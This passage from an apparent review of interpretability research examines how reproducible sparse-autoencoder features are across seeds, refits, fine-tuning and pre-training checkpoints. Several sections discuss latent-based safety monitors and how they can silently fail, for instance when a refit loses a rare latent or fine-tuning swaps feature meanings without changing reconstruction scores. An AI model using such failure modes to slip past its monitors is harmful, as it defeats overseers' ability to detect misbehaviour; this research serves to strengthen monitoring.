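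The length of training also affects how similar dictionaries from different seeds become. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, fitted dictionaries to a small transformer trained on arithmetic. The reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), but the decoder vectors of different seeds kept growing more alike for over 1,000 epochs. Their mean best cosine levelled off at 0.73, 2.44 times the chance level. In *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, the similarity of dictionaries fitted with little compute stayed within 1.5% of chance even though reconstruction seemed to have converged. Dictionaries compared at that point may have barely begun to become similar.

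In the GPT-2 experiment, the unstable share fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion training tokens.

### Unstable latents and reproducible subspaces

Gerasimov and colleagues next tested how much the unstable latents matter by switching latents off. Stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, so the researchers switched off four unstable latents for every stable one, which more than makes up for the difference. Switching off stable latents still did far more damage, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the real activations.

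Stable and unstable latents also respond to different things. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4% of the unstable descriptions and 32% of the stable ones. Most unstable latents therefore seem to be minor detectors of spelling and punctuation. But the masking test measures average damage over ordinary text, so a latent that detects a rare and dangerous request could be unstable, contribute almost nothing to that average, and still be the one a safety team wants.

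One might suppose that the unstable latents are just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues argue instead that many of them are different descriptions of the same part of activation space. Suppose a model uses a plane for some family of related properties. One dictionary describes it with the decoder vectors

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87)

and another with

(−1, 0), (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87).

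Either set can produce any point in the plane from at most two latents, assuming the encoder finds the right strengths. For example, the activation (1.5, 0.87) is 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (−0.5, 0.87) in the first set and 2 × (0.5, 0.87) + 1 × (0.5, −0.87) in the second. Both sums use two latents with strengths 2 and 1, so neither reconstruction error nor sparsity favours one description here. Yet the best cosine between a vector in one set and a vector in the other is 0.5, so a matching threshold of 0.7 would give no matches even though both dictionaries describe the same plane.

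GPT-2's dictionaries show some signs of this. The main directions of variation among one dictionary's unstable latents account for the unstable latents in other dictionaries nearly as well as for its own. Gerasimov and colleagues showed that the mechanism can work in artificial data, which they built from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the directions lying in a single plane. Dictionaries trained with different seeds recovered the other 80 directions almost every time, but directions from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

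The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than the example of a plane suggests. The unstable latents there spread over more than half of the dimensions, so it is less surprising that two dictionaries agree on the region. Gerasimov and colleagues also say their results do not prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) provides further support. An attribution graph estimates how strongly each latent at one layer affects each latent at the next. Li fitted dictionaries with different seeds to two layers of Pythia-70M and tried to reconstruct one seed's graph from another's. One-to-one matching scored 0.22, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Writing each decoder vector as a combination of a few vectors from the other dictionary raised the score to 0.57. A single counterpart was enough for only 20% of the decoder vectors.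 Much of what appears to be missing under one-to-one matching is therefore present in the other dictionary, spread over several latents.

Even when a latent has a good counterpart in the second dictionary, that counterpart may not be active. For latents active in the first dictionary, Li's combinations scored 0.85 when they could include any latent in the second dictionary, but 0.47 when they could include only its active ones. Most of the loss came from latents that narrowly missed the TopK cutoff. The loss was almost as large for two dictionaries with the same initial weights but a different order of training data, so fixing the initial weights does not remove all refit noise.

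None of this affects a monitor built on one latent of a frozen dictionary, because nobody refits the dictionary. The problem arises when the monitor's operator fits a new dictionary and looks for the latent's replacement. In the plane example, no single latent replaces the old one, although a probe trained on labelled examples could read the old direction as well as before.

### Splitting without any change in the model

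A larger dictionary can make a feature appear to split, as with the base64 latents, but it can also make features appear to merge. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues illustrate merging with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary has six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger one may have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square".

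The larger dictionary is sparser in this case, but not more accurate. Suppose blue has the direction (1, 0) and square has the direction (0, 1), so a blue square produces the activation (1, 1). If the training penalty is the sum of the latents' strengths, the small dictionary has a penalty of 2, because it uses two latents at strength 1. A single blue-square latent with direction (0.71, 0.71) reconstructs the same activation at a strength of 1.41. Training therefore favours the combined latent whenever the dictionary has room for it.

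If a researcher used six latents before fine-tuning and nine afterwards, the blue latent would seem to split into three and also to merge with the square latent, although neither change would have happened in the model. The merge would seem to occur because the blue-square latent has a cosine of 0.71 with both the blue and square latents.

Leask and colleagues also tested whether larger dictionaries capture information that smaller ones miss, by moving individual latents from a larger GPT-2 dictionary into a smaller one fitted to the same layer. Some latents improved the reconstruction, so they carried information missing from the smaller dictionary. Others made it worse because they duplicated information already there. The latents that improved the reconstruction tended to have a best cosine similarity below 0.7 with the smaller dictionary's latents. This threshold is only a rule of thumb,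 since the researchers chose it after looking at the data and used 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B.

Because these new latents exist, a latent that appears after fine-tuning and clearly improves the reconstruction may represent a feature that the model already had but the old dictionary left out, so its appearance alone doesn't show that fine-tuning created the feature. Keeping the dictionary size and sparsity fixed makes this less likely, but each refit still leaves out different features.

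### Refitting on a frozen model

Some researchers try to limit refit noise with a warm start, in which each checkpoint's dictionary starts from the weights of the previous checkpoint's dictionary. Xu and colleagues do this for pre-training. A warm start keeps the latents in the same order and avoids a new random start at every checkpoint. But training the dictionary further can still move its decoder vectors, even if the model has not changed.

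*Null-step control for SAE feature drift* is the data release for an anonymous paper, *Retraining Is the Confound*. The authors followed five fine-tuning runs of a small model. One used supervised fine-tuning and four used reinforcement learning, including one with shuffled labels. At each checkpoint they fitted warm-started dictionaries to four layers, for a total of 112 dictionaries. For the control, called a null step, they retrained the base model's dictionary by the same recipe on activations from the frozen base model, so any change in the dictionary must come from the refitting. They repeated the null step with 44 seeds across the four layers and also ran chains of seven null steps.

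Suppose a decoder vector turns by 12° between two checkpoints and by 11° in a null step. Only part of the 12° should then be credited to fine-tuning. If fine-tuning and the source of the null-step change turn the vector in unrelated directions, small angles combine roughly like the two shorter sides of a right triangle, and fine-tuning accounts for about √(12² − 11²) = 4.8°.

For JumpReLU dictionaries at layer 18, the release gives a "raw share" of 95.1%, or 91.3% after a correction for latents that stayed frozen. It does not define this share, and the definition can change the result. In the example above, the null step accounts for 92% of the movement measured by angle but 84% measured by squared angle. The 95.1% and 91.3% figures therefore do not reliably show how much feature drift comes from refitting. The control's design is more useful than these figures, because anyone who tracks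 features with refitted dictionaries can copy it.

The direction in which a latent moves could also help separate the causes. If several refits on a fine-tuned checkpoint all turn the latent the same way, while null steps turn it in different directions, the model is the more likely cause. However, null steps may also agree with one another if the base dictionary had not finished converging, which Liu's results make plausible, so a fair test has to compare the two sets of directions.

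The authors state that they repeated only the dictionary fitting, so every chain for a given type of fine-tuning describes the same sequence of checkpoints. The null step can therefore show how far refitting moves a latent, but not whether the rest of the movement would recur if someone repeated the fine-tuning. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), which follows models trained repeatedly on their own output, has the same limitation. Its error bars cover the variation between dictionary fits, but each sequence of models comes from a single training run.

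### Repeating the training

In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) repeated the training instead. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model, to call software functions, running each of three methods several times. They trained LoRA adapters with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They trained all the weights with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt.

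They used the same two frozen dictionaries for every model, one at layer 14 and one at layer 22, so refit noise could not affect the comparison. For each pair of latents, one from each layer, they multiplied the two activations and averaged the product over 500 texts. The 10,000 pairs with the highest averages are the edges of a co-activation graph. The distance between two graphs is the fraction of their distinct edges that appear in only one of them.

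| Training | Distance from base to trained model | Distance between reruns | Trained models farther from base than any two reruns are from each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 0.0571–0.0615 | 0.0344–0.0381 | 5 of 5 |
| DPO, 12 steps | 0.0317–0.0336 | 0.0298–0.0325 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.0317–0.0356 | 0.0303–0.0334 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, 60 steps | 0.0317–0.0367 | 0.0294–0.0329 | 3 of 4 |
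| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0 of 5 |

SFT replaces about 300 of the base model's 10,000 edges, while two SFT runs differ from each other by about 185. The difference between reruns is therefore more than half as large as the change measured in a single before-and-after comparison. The change from SFT is still clearly larger, and this was also true on Llama 3.1 8B, where the distances were 0.044 to 0.045 from the base and 0.022 to 0.026 between reruns.

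These numbers also imply that two SFT runs share about 70% of their changes to the base graph. Each run makes about 600 changes, with 300 edges lost and 300 gained. Two runs with no changes in common would differ from each other in 1,200 places, but they actually differ in about 370, so about 415 of each run's changes are shared ((1,200 − 370) / 2). A researcher who studied one run and attributed every changed edge to SFT would be wrong about the other 30%, which depend on the run.

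For DPO, the same calculation gives slightly more than half. This is close to the value expected if the base model were just another rerun, which is the assumption behind the test. But every run starts from the base model. If each run changed it independently and at random, the runs should have few changes in common, unless the same borderline edges tend to flip in any run. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the base is not really a rerun, and that a result within the range of rerun noise cannot rule out a change common to all the runs. DPO may well have a small reproducible effect that this test is too weak to detect.

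The GRPO result needs similar care. The GRPO runs improved at calling functions, so the training changed the model in some way, but the graphs came from general text, where such a change might not show. The five runs also differed in length, and one used a different reward, so the distances between reruns span a wider range than they would if only the random seeds differed.

A small number of reruns limits what any such comparison can prove. Suppose that fine-tuning changes the graph no more than a rerun does, so that the base and the k reruns are k + 1 interchangeable checkpoints. Each is then equally likely to be the odd one out. The probability that the base is farther from every run than any two runs are from each other is therefore

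p ≤ 1/(k + 1)

The original SFT model was 17.8 standard deviations beyond the average distance between reruns, but four runs give little information about how often extreme distances occur, so the bound on p is still 0.2. Reaching the conventional 0.05 takes at least 19 reruns. Chen and colleagues later did 20 SFT runs, and all 20 were outside the range, which gives p ≤ 1/21, or 0.048.

Comparing two training methods takes fewer runs. At 29 steps, all four SFT runs were farther from the base than any of the four DPO runs. If the method made no difference, the chance of the two groups separating completely, in either direction, would be 1 in 35. But the SFT runs also used a learning rate ten times as high, which may explain some or all of the gap.

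Differences in hardware can be mistaken for effects of training. Rebuilding a graph on a different type of graphics processor changed it about as much as a rerun did. In an earlier analysis that mixed processor types, the number of DPO models outside the range rose from 0 to 2 to 4 as training got longer, which looked like an effect that grew with training. When all the graphs were built on one type of processor, the counts were 3, 1 and 3, and Chen and colleagues withdrew the claim.

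The comparison also has to include the base model. In the GRPO models, a few latents at layer 22 received a large share of the graph's total weight, but the weight was just as concentrated in the base model, where 1% of the active latents received 42.7% of it. Someone who examined only the GRPO models might have taken this concentration for a sign of reinforcement learning.

A reproducible change may not involve an interesting concept. Most of the edges that SFT dropped and GRPO kept led to a single latent, which fires on most tokens and responds to numbers, whitespace and markup.

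### Making dictionaries more reproducible

A better dictionary can reduce refit noise but not rerun noise, which researchers can measure only by training the model again. The simplest way to reduce refit noise is to choose a different type of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types at about 60 active latents per token. With ReLU, 0.3% of latents were unstable and the dictionary explained 83.3% of the variance. With TopK, 9.8% were unstable and it explained 89.2%. JumpReLU did well on both measures, with 3.4% of latents unstable and 88.4% of the variance explained.

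Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU SAEs more reproducible than TopK SAEs. However, *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) reports that Song and colleagues found the opposite in their chosen settings. Differences in the number of dead latents may explain part of the conflict. The ranking of SAE types is therefore unsettled, and a team would benefit from measuring refit noise on its own model.

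Pooling dictionaries is another remedy, but it takes more compute. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the decoder vectors of several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the resulting dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. Each pooled dictionary requires several full fits, which a team tracking many checkpoints would have to repeat for every checkpoint. The selection also tends to discard rare latents, because unstable latents fire less often. Further training made some of the selected latents less reproducible again, which suggests that the discarded directions had some use.

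In aligned training, Brzozowski and Chung address the weak link between a latent's encoder row and its decoder vector. They force the inner product of the two to equal 1. If d is the decoder vector and a is a row of freely trained numbers, the encoder row is

w = a + ((1 − a·d) / ‖d‖²) d

For d = (1, 0) and a = (0.2, 0.5), this gives w = (1, 0.5), whose inner product with d is 1. The method has no extra settings to tune. It made dictionaries trained from different seeds more alike throughout training. It also almost eliminated dead latents, which made up about 20% of a standard ReLU dictionary of 4,096 latents.

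The tests covered only Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. The constraint is also limited, because both dictionaries in the plane example could satisfy it. It ties each detector to its own decoder vector but doesn't favour one set of decoder vectors over another.

The most disputed remedy is the archetypal SAE, which Fel, Lubana and colleagues developed for vision models (*Archetypal SAE*, 2025). They fitted TopK dictionaries to DINOv2, a vision model, with different seeds and found that matched features had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5. Their method requires each decoder vector to be a weighted average of real activations or, in a relaxed version, to stay close to such an average. In practice, the averages use a fixed set of cluster centres computed from the data. They reported much more stable dictionaries and attributed this to the constraint.

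Brzozowski and Chung object that the archetypal runs all started from the same cluster centres, so their dictionaries were identical before training, while the ordinary runs started from random vectors. To separate the effect of the shared start from that of the archetypal method, they gave an ordinary TopK dictionary the same starting vectors. The distances below are one minus the average matched cosine between two runs, so lower values mean the runs are more alike.

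| Dictionary | Distance, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia-160m | Variance explained, Pythia-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 | 91.4% |

The ordinary dictionary with a shared start was the most reproducible on both models, so the agreement does not come from the archetypal constraint. In a separate test on Pythia, archetypal dictionaries began from different random starts. The distance between them fell from 0.88 to about 0.35 over 50 million tokens, while the distance between ordinary dictionaries fell to 0.17. The constraint therefore seems to slow convergence.

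Brzozowski and Chung also found that the published code did not subtract the average activation before computing the cluster centres, which makes all the centres lean in the same direction. On Pythia, two different centres had an average cosine of 0.36 before the average was subtracted and almost exactly 0 afterwards, so the uncorrected scores would look too good. Their objection to the original comparison does not depend on scale, though their own experiments are small. They used one class of images and one layer of one language model, and did not try other settings.

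A shared start is still useful for comparing checkpoints because it removes some refit noise with little extra effort. But vectors that barely move from their shared start can hide real changes along with the noise. A warm start carries the same risk, and a null step does not expose it, because a vector that barely moves will also look stable in the control. Researchers can check for this by repeating the whole comparison from several unrelated random starts. If a latent appears in both checkpoints' dictionaries each time, a common starting point cannot be the reason.

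## How features form, rotate and settle during pre-training

Pre-training turns random weights into a working language model, so most of the model's features must form during this process. Researchers can study how this happens only if the developer has released checkpoints from the middle of training. Many use Pythia, whose models each have 154 public checkpoints between step 0 and step 143,000.

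### Two ways to follow a latent

SAE-Track, the method of Xu and colleagues, is the chain of warm-started SAEs mentioned earlier. They treat latents with the same index, for example latent 500, as the same latent in every SAE, so they don't need to match latents between SAEs. For Pythia-410M, their main model, they fitted the first SAE on 300 million tokens and each later one on 5 or 15 million. They fitted an SAE to each of the first 33 checkpoints, up to step 22,000, and to every fifth one after that.

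The other method fits a single crosscoder to many checkpoints at once. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, were the first to use crosscoders in this way. If a^θ(x) is the activation of checkpoint θ on token x, the crosscoder computes

f(x) = σ(Σ_θ W_enc^θ a^θ(x) + b_enc)

â^θ(x) = W_dec^θ f(x) + b_dec^θ

All checkpoints share the same latent activations f(x). Training reduces the total squared error plus a sparsity penalty. For each latent and checkpoint, the penalty grows with the latent's activation times the norm of its decoder vector at that checkpoint.

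The decoder norm therefore indicates whether a feature is present. Suppose a French latent is active on a French sentence. At a checkpoint with no French feature yet, a nonzero decoder vector would add a false component to the reconstruction and increase the penalty, so training pushes the vector towards zero. If the decoder vectors at three successive checkpoints are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the feature formed between the first and the second and rotated by about 53° between the second and the third.

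Ge and colleagues checked this reading with linear probes. For each latent and checkpoint, they trained a probe to predict when the latent would fire from that checkpoint's activations. The probe's error had an average correlation of −0.867 with the decoder norm, so probes were generally more accurate for features with longer decoder vectors. This supports using the decoder norm to measure how well a linear readout can detect a feature. It is weaker evidence about whether the model has learned to use the feature, and *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) cautions against assuming that probe performance tracks acquisition directly.

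### The turning point near step 1,000

Ge and colleagues fitted crosscoders to a middle layer of Pythia-160M (98,304 latents) and Pythia-6.9B (32,768 latents), using 32 checkpoints of each model. They found two main groups of latents. Initialization latents already exist in the untrained network. They weaken suddenly and recover around step 128, then slowly fade. Emergent latents mostly begin to form around step 1,000 and peak at various later points.

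On average, the decoder directions of Pythia-160M's emergent latents before about step 1,000 were nearly orthogonal to those after it. The directions then rotated more slowly, and at the end of training they still clearly resembled those from just after that step.

The sharp change to near-orthogonal directions may reflect features forming more than existing features rotating. Before an emergent latent forms, its decoder vector is very short, and the direction of a very short vector can be mostly noise. The slower change afterwards is better evidence of rotation, because the latents are clearly present in both checkpoints being compared. The timing is also approximate, since the public checkpoints jump from step 512 to step 1,000 and then to step 2,000.

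Ge and colleagues propose that the model first learns simple statistics. Early in training, its predictions come close to the true frequencies of single tokens and token pairs, and its loss approaches the lowest value those statistics allow. To improve further, it needs features that respond to more of the context.

Behaviour changes at about the same time. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) tested whether Pythia-1B prefers verbs that agree with their subjects. The model's accuracy rose from about 50% (chance) to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. Pythia trains on about 2 million tokens per step, so step 1,000 falls within this range, at about 2 billion tokens. But the main jump for BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, came at 6 billion tokens, and OLMo-1B, from the Allen Institute for AI, was still consolidating at 33 billion. The step-1,000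 timing is therefore best seen as specific to Pythia.

### How long features last

Ge and colleagues define a latent's lifetime as the number of checkpoints at which its decoder norm exceeds 0.3. Most emergent latents in Pythia-160M lasted more than 60% of the checkpoints. This isn't the same as 60% of training, because 20 of the 32 checkpoints come before step 10,000.

The checkpoints are unevenly spaced, and only 21 of the 32 are from step 1,000 or later, so a latent that forms at step 1,000 and survives to the end has a lifetime of 66%. This strengthens the result, because an emergent latent that exceeds 60% must have been present at almost every checkpoint from step 1,000 on. It also weakens the result, because lifetime depends on how early a latent forms as well as how durable it is. A latent that forms after step 10,000 can't exceed 38%, even if it survives to the end.

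Measured lifetimes can also be too short because a crosscoder may split one feature into several latents over time. Ge and colleagues found three latents that all fired on long passages of repeated text. Each appeared and disappeared abruptly, during a different period of training. They searched for latents with similar directions and found three in a crosscoder with 6,144 latents and eight in one with 98,304, although almost every checkpoint after step 2,000 used just one of them. Someone who looked at a single latent would conclude that the feature had disappeared. This splitting mainly affected latents that fire often, and Ge and colleagues suggest that subtle changes in when the feature fires cause it.

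More complex features tend to form later, but the tendency is weak. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 emergent latents from 1 to 5 from the text that most activated them. The correlation between complexity and the time of peak strength was 0.309, so timing accounts for about 10% of the variation in complexity. Specific types of latent show a clearer order. In Pythia-6.9B, latents that respond to the previous token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction latents, which help the model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text, appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

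### Directions that keep moving after the meaning settles

Xu and colleagues followed 256 randomly chosen latents in Pythia-410M and sorted their histories into three patterns by reading the text that activated them most:

- **Maintaining:** a latent keeps responding to the same token, often from step 0.
- **Shifting:** a latent changes what it responds to, either to another token or to a broader concept.
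- **Grouping:** a latent that first fires on unrelated text gradually settles on one token or concept.

Some changes don't fit a single pattern. One latent fired on the word "firm" throughout training but came to respond to only one of its meanings. At step 0, its strongest examples included both "absolutely firm" and "landscape design firm". By the end, they were all about companies.

One measure of formation, which doesn't require reading examples, uses the 25 tokens that activated each latent most at the end of training. At each earlier checkpoint, it is the similarity among the model's activations on those tokens minus the similarity among its activations on randomly chosen tokens. This measure mostly rose gradually for latents that represent concepts, but was usually high from the start for latents tied to single tokens.

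They then compared each decoder vector with its final direction. The cosine similarity was low at first, rose quickly and then levelled off at a high value. They call a latent "formed" once it has the meaning it keeps until the end of training. They found that the decoder vectors of formed latents continued to move. If this is correct, a feature can keep its meaning while a readout fixed to its old direction gets worse.

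Refit noise may affect SAE-Track's results. The method trains its SAE further at every checkpoint, and the null-step control showed that further training moves decoder vectors even when the model is frozen. Xu and colleagues did not check for this noise by refitting an SAE on an unchanged checkpoint.

As a control, they ran the chain backwards, from the final checkpoint to the first, because they worried that SAEs fitted early might use up latents that later features needed, making the directions appear to converge. The backward chain gave similar results, which helps to answer that worry. But it also refits the SAE at every step. If each refit turned a vector slightly at random, its similarity to the final direction would decline with distance from the final checkpoint, whichever way the chain ran. The control therefore can't separate movement in the model from movement caused by refitting.

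The vectors moved little in the late refits, even though these used as much data as most of the earlier ones. If refitting adds a similar amount of movement each time, it could explain much of the small late movement but not the large early changes.

The crosscoder is better evidence here, because Ge and colleagues fitted all the checkpoints together and gave them the same initial decoder vectors. If two checkpoints were identical, their decoder vectors would receive the same updates and stay equal. The slow rotation after step 1,000 must therefore come from differences between the models' activations. Crosscoders also have artefacts, especially when used to identify latents that belong to only one model. They also give each latent the same activations at every checkpoint, so they can't independently show that its meaning stayed fixed. Together, the two studies make it likely that directions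 keep rotating after meanings settle, at least for a while. It remains uncertain how much of the late movement in SAE-Track is real.

A learned map might compensate for such movement. Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) tested this on seven small models in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, using matrix factorisation instead of SAEs. They mapped concept strengths from each checkpoint to the final one, then used the mapped strengths to rebuild the final model's activations. The typical squared error was 1.006, where 1 is the error from always guessing the average activation. Part of this error came from a sparsity penalty that suppressed most concepts. Substituting these poor reconstructions still lowered accuracy on the target token by only 2.7 percentage points, so the accuracy test provides little evidence about whether early concepts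 survive.

### Features that are present but not used

A long decoder vector shows that a feature is present, but the model may not use it for a given task. Bayazit and colleagues therefore measured how much each latent contributes to subject–verb agreement. After "The octopi", for example, the correct verb is "have" and the wrong one is "has". They define the error score

m = log p(wrong) − log p(correct)

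A latent's indirect effect (IE) is the increase in m when its activation is set to zero. They estimated this from gradients, then calculated each checkpoint's share of the total effect. For three checkpoints, the relative indirect effect (RelIE) of checkpoint c is

RelIE_c = |IE_c| / (|IE_1| + |IE_2| + |IE_3|)

Crosscoders with 16,384 latents were fitted to pairs and triplets of checkpoints from Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and BLOOM-1B. The checkpoints were chosen at points where accuracy or activations changed noticeably. The table shows the shares for four latents in Pythia-1B.

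| What the latent responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letters "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| "man", alone or inside another word | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The model generally shifted from relying on latents for particular tokens to relying on latents for grammatical categories. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would suggest that it had relied steadily on the latent for "man", but at the middle checkpoint, after 4 billion tokens, that latent contributed almost nothing. Pythia-1B's accuracy was about the same at 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, yet many of its most important latents differed, so stable accuracy is weak evidence that the features behind it are stable.

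In BLOOM-1B, some features specific to one language seemed to merge. At 6 billion tokens, the model had a latent for main verbs in English only. Later in training, it had more latents shared between languages, including one for relative pronouns such as "que", "that" and "who". By 341 billion tokens, the most important latents for agreement overlapped more across languages, especially those in Latin script. Hindi shared mostly punctuation latents with the others.

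To check RelIE, Bayazit and colleagues removed each task's ten most important latents one at a time and measured the damage at pairs of checkpoints. RelIE's ranking of the latents closely matched the ranking by measured damage, with average rank correlations of 0.945 for Pythia and 0.952 for OLMo. Rankings by relative decoder norm matched less closely, at 0.787 and 0.843. The comparison somewhat favours RelIE, because the researchers selected the ten latents by their estimated effects.

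RelIE measures only the relative size of a latent's effects across checkpoints, so a latent with effects of 0.001, 0 and 0 has the same RelIE as one with effects of 1, 0 and 0. It ignores signs, so a latent that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another appears equally important at both. The crosscoder also misses some of what the model uses. Replacing Pythia's activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions raised the loss by 0.03 nats at 1 billion training tokens and by 0.54 nats at 286 billion.

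Ge and colleagues found a similar turnover when the model processed sentences like "The teachers near the desk are". Three latents that detect phrases between the subject and the verb were each the largest contributor at different points in training. Removing a few dozen top latents reliably impaired the model on this and other simple tasks. Keeping only the top latents usually restored performance, but not on a task where the model must identify who receives an object.

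### The long-lived features of Pythia

In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) looked for features that last through nearly all of training. They fitted SAEs independently to four layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at seven checkpoints, then matched latents between consecutive checkpoints by activation correlation. They call a latent a persistent carrier if they could follow it through at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. Pythia-160M had 51 carriers and Pythia-410M had 49.

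Stecher and colleagues found that 37 of the 51 carriers in the smaller model, and 29 of the 49 in the larger, existed by step 1,000, within the first 1% of training. At that point, the smaller model's loss was still over 5 nats, compared with about 2.9 at the end. But the definition of a carrier favours early features, because a latent first seen after step 40,000 can't appear at the required four checkpoints. When they required all six checkpoints, 100% of carriers had formed by step 1,000. This follows from the definition, since step 1,000 is one of the six, but they took it as a stronger sign of early commitment.

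Refit noise probably also affects which latents qualify. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the latents that fired most broadly at step 1,000 survived to the end, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest. Rarely firing latents are also less likely to reappear in a refit, as in the GPT-2 experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, so some narrow features may have persisted in the model without being found again by the independent SAEs. Other seeds changed the number of carriers by at most 12%, but the carriers may not have been the same features.

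To test whether the carriers matter, the researchers removed all of them at once, across all four layers, and compared the increase in loss with that from removing each of two other groups of about the same size. The first group was broad short-lived latents. Like many carriers, these fire on text that covers the firing patterns of many other latents, but they did not last as long. The second group was narrow latents, which do not cover the firing patterns of any others. The table gives the increase in loss in nats, with 95% confidence intervals.

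| Latents removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent carriers | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Broad short-lived latents | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Narrow latents | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

The result is clearer in the larger model, where carriers matter more than either comparison group and the intervals don't overlap. In the smaller model, the intervals for carriers and broad short-lived latents overlap considerably. Stecher and colleagues emphasise that removing carriers from the smaller model did about 91 times as much damage as removing narrow latents, but the denominator of that ratio is indistinguishable from zero. In the larger model, the ratio is about 2.

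In an appendix, the researchers divided the smaller model's carriers by how confidently a language model could label them. Removing the 19 with low-confidence labels, many of which fire on encoding errors and fragments of characters, raised the loss by 0.91 nats, while removing the 32 with clearer meanings raised it by 0.001, which is indistinguishable from zero. The 0.91 estimate has a very wide interval (0.06 to 2.55), but there is no sign that the understandable carriers support much of the model's performance. The carriers may be a stable core for low-level text processing, and their stability gives little reason to expect that a concept useful for monitoring will be equally stable.

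The carriers' activations at step 1,000 already correlated well with their final activations, while their decoder directions were almost unrelated to the final ones. This fits the finding that meaning settles before direction, but the matching method contributes to the pattern because it selects latents with similar activations and ignores their directions. Putting the step-1,000 decoder vectors back into the final SAEs raised the loss by 0.96 nats in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger, slightly more than removing the carriers altogether. Random directions might have done similar damage, but the paper doesn't test them.

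Late training can also bring abrupt changes. In the last layer of Pythia-160M, the number of active latents fell from 612 at step 80,000 to 39 at step 120,000. The model's loss continued to improve, so a developer tracking only the loss would have missed the drop. An SAE fitted on ten times as much data had 38 active latents at the end of training, compared with 37 in the original fit, so a short fit doesn't explain the collapse. The activations had become concentrated in far fewer dimensions. The last layer of Pythia-410M showed no such collapse.

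### What small open models can show about frontier models

Intermediate checkpoints are rarely public. Xu and colleagues list several families that release them, including Pythia, OLMo and OLMo 2, with models of up to 13 billion parameters. The 176-billion-parameter BLOOM model has 21 public intermediate checkpoints. Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 have none, although their final weights are available. The largest model in the tracking studies above has 6.9 billion parameters, and most of the models have about a billion or fewer.

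These models show that a direction can rotate while its feature keeps roughly the same meaning, that a model can change the features it uses without changing its accuracy, and that one layer can reorganise itself late in training. We can't assume that frontier models are exempt without checking. But the particular numbers may not carry over. Even among billion-parameter models, the timing of the early jump differs, and nobody has shown how feature lifetimes or the number of long-lived features change at much larger scales. The tasks are also limited to things that small models can do, such as grammar and copying, so they don't show when features for deception or planning would form.

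The results may also make finished models look more settled than they are. Pythia's learning rate falls during training, so feature directions could move less near the end partly because the training steps are smaller. Resuming training at a higher rate could make them move again. Frontier models also go through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which these checkpoints don't cover. Their developers have the intermediate checkpoints and could run the same analyses privately, although a crosscoder needs memory and computation in proportion to the number of checkpoints.

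## Does a dictionary from before fine-tuning still work afterwards?

Fitting a new dictionary takes a lot of computation and adds refit noise, so a team that has fine-tuned a model may prefer to keep the old dictionary. To check whether this is safe, researchers run a transfer test, in which they freeze the base model's SAE, feed it the fine-tuned model's activations and measure how well it describes them.

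### What the transfer test measures

The test usually has three parts. The first is the fraction of variance unexplained,

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

where x̂ is the reconstruction of the activation x, x̄ is the average activation, and E is an average over tokens. A perfect reconstruction has an FVU of 0, and always guessing x̄ gives 1. The second part is the average number of active latents per token. A sharp rise suggests that the activations no longer resemble those the SAE learned from, although a TopK SAE can't show this because it fixes the number in advance. The third is the spliced loss. Researchers replace the activation with its reconstruction, let the later layers finish the prediction, and record how much the next-token loss rises.

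A dictionary can pass all three parts even when its labels have become wrong. For example, if fine-tuning swaps the directions of French and Spanish, the latent labelled "French" will fire on Spanish. The old dictionary still reconstructs every activation exactly with one latent, so none of the three measures changes.

### Results from 2024

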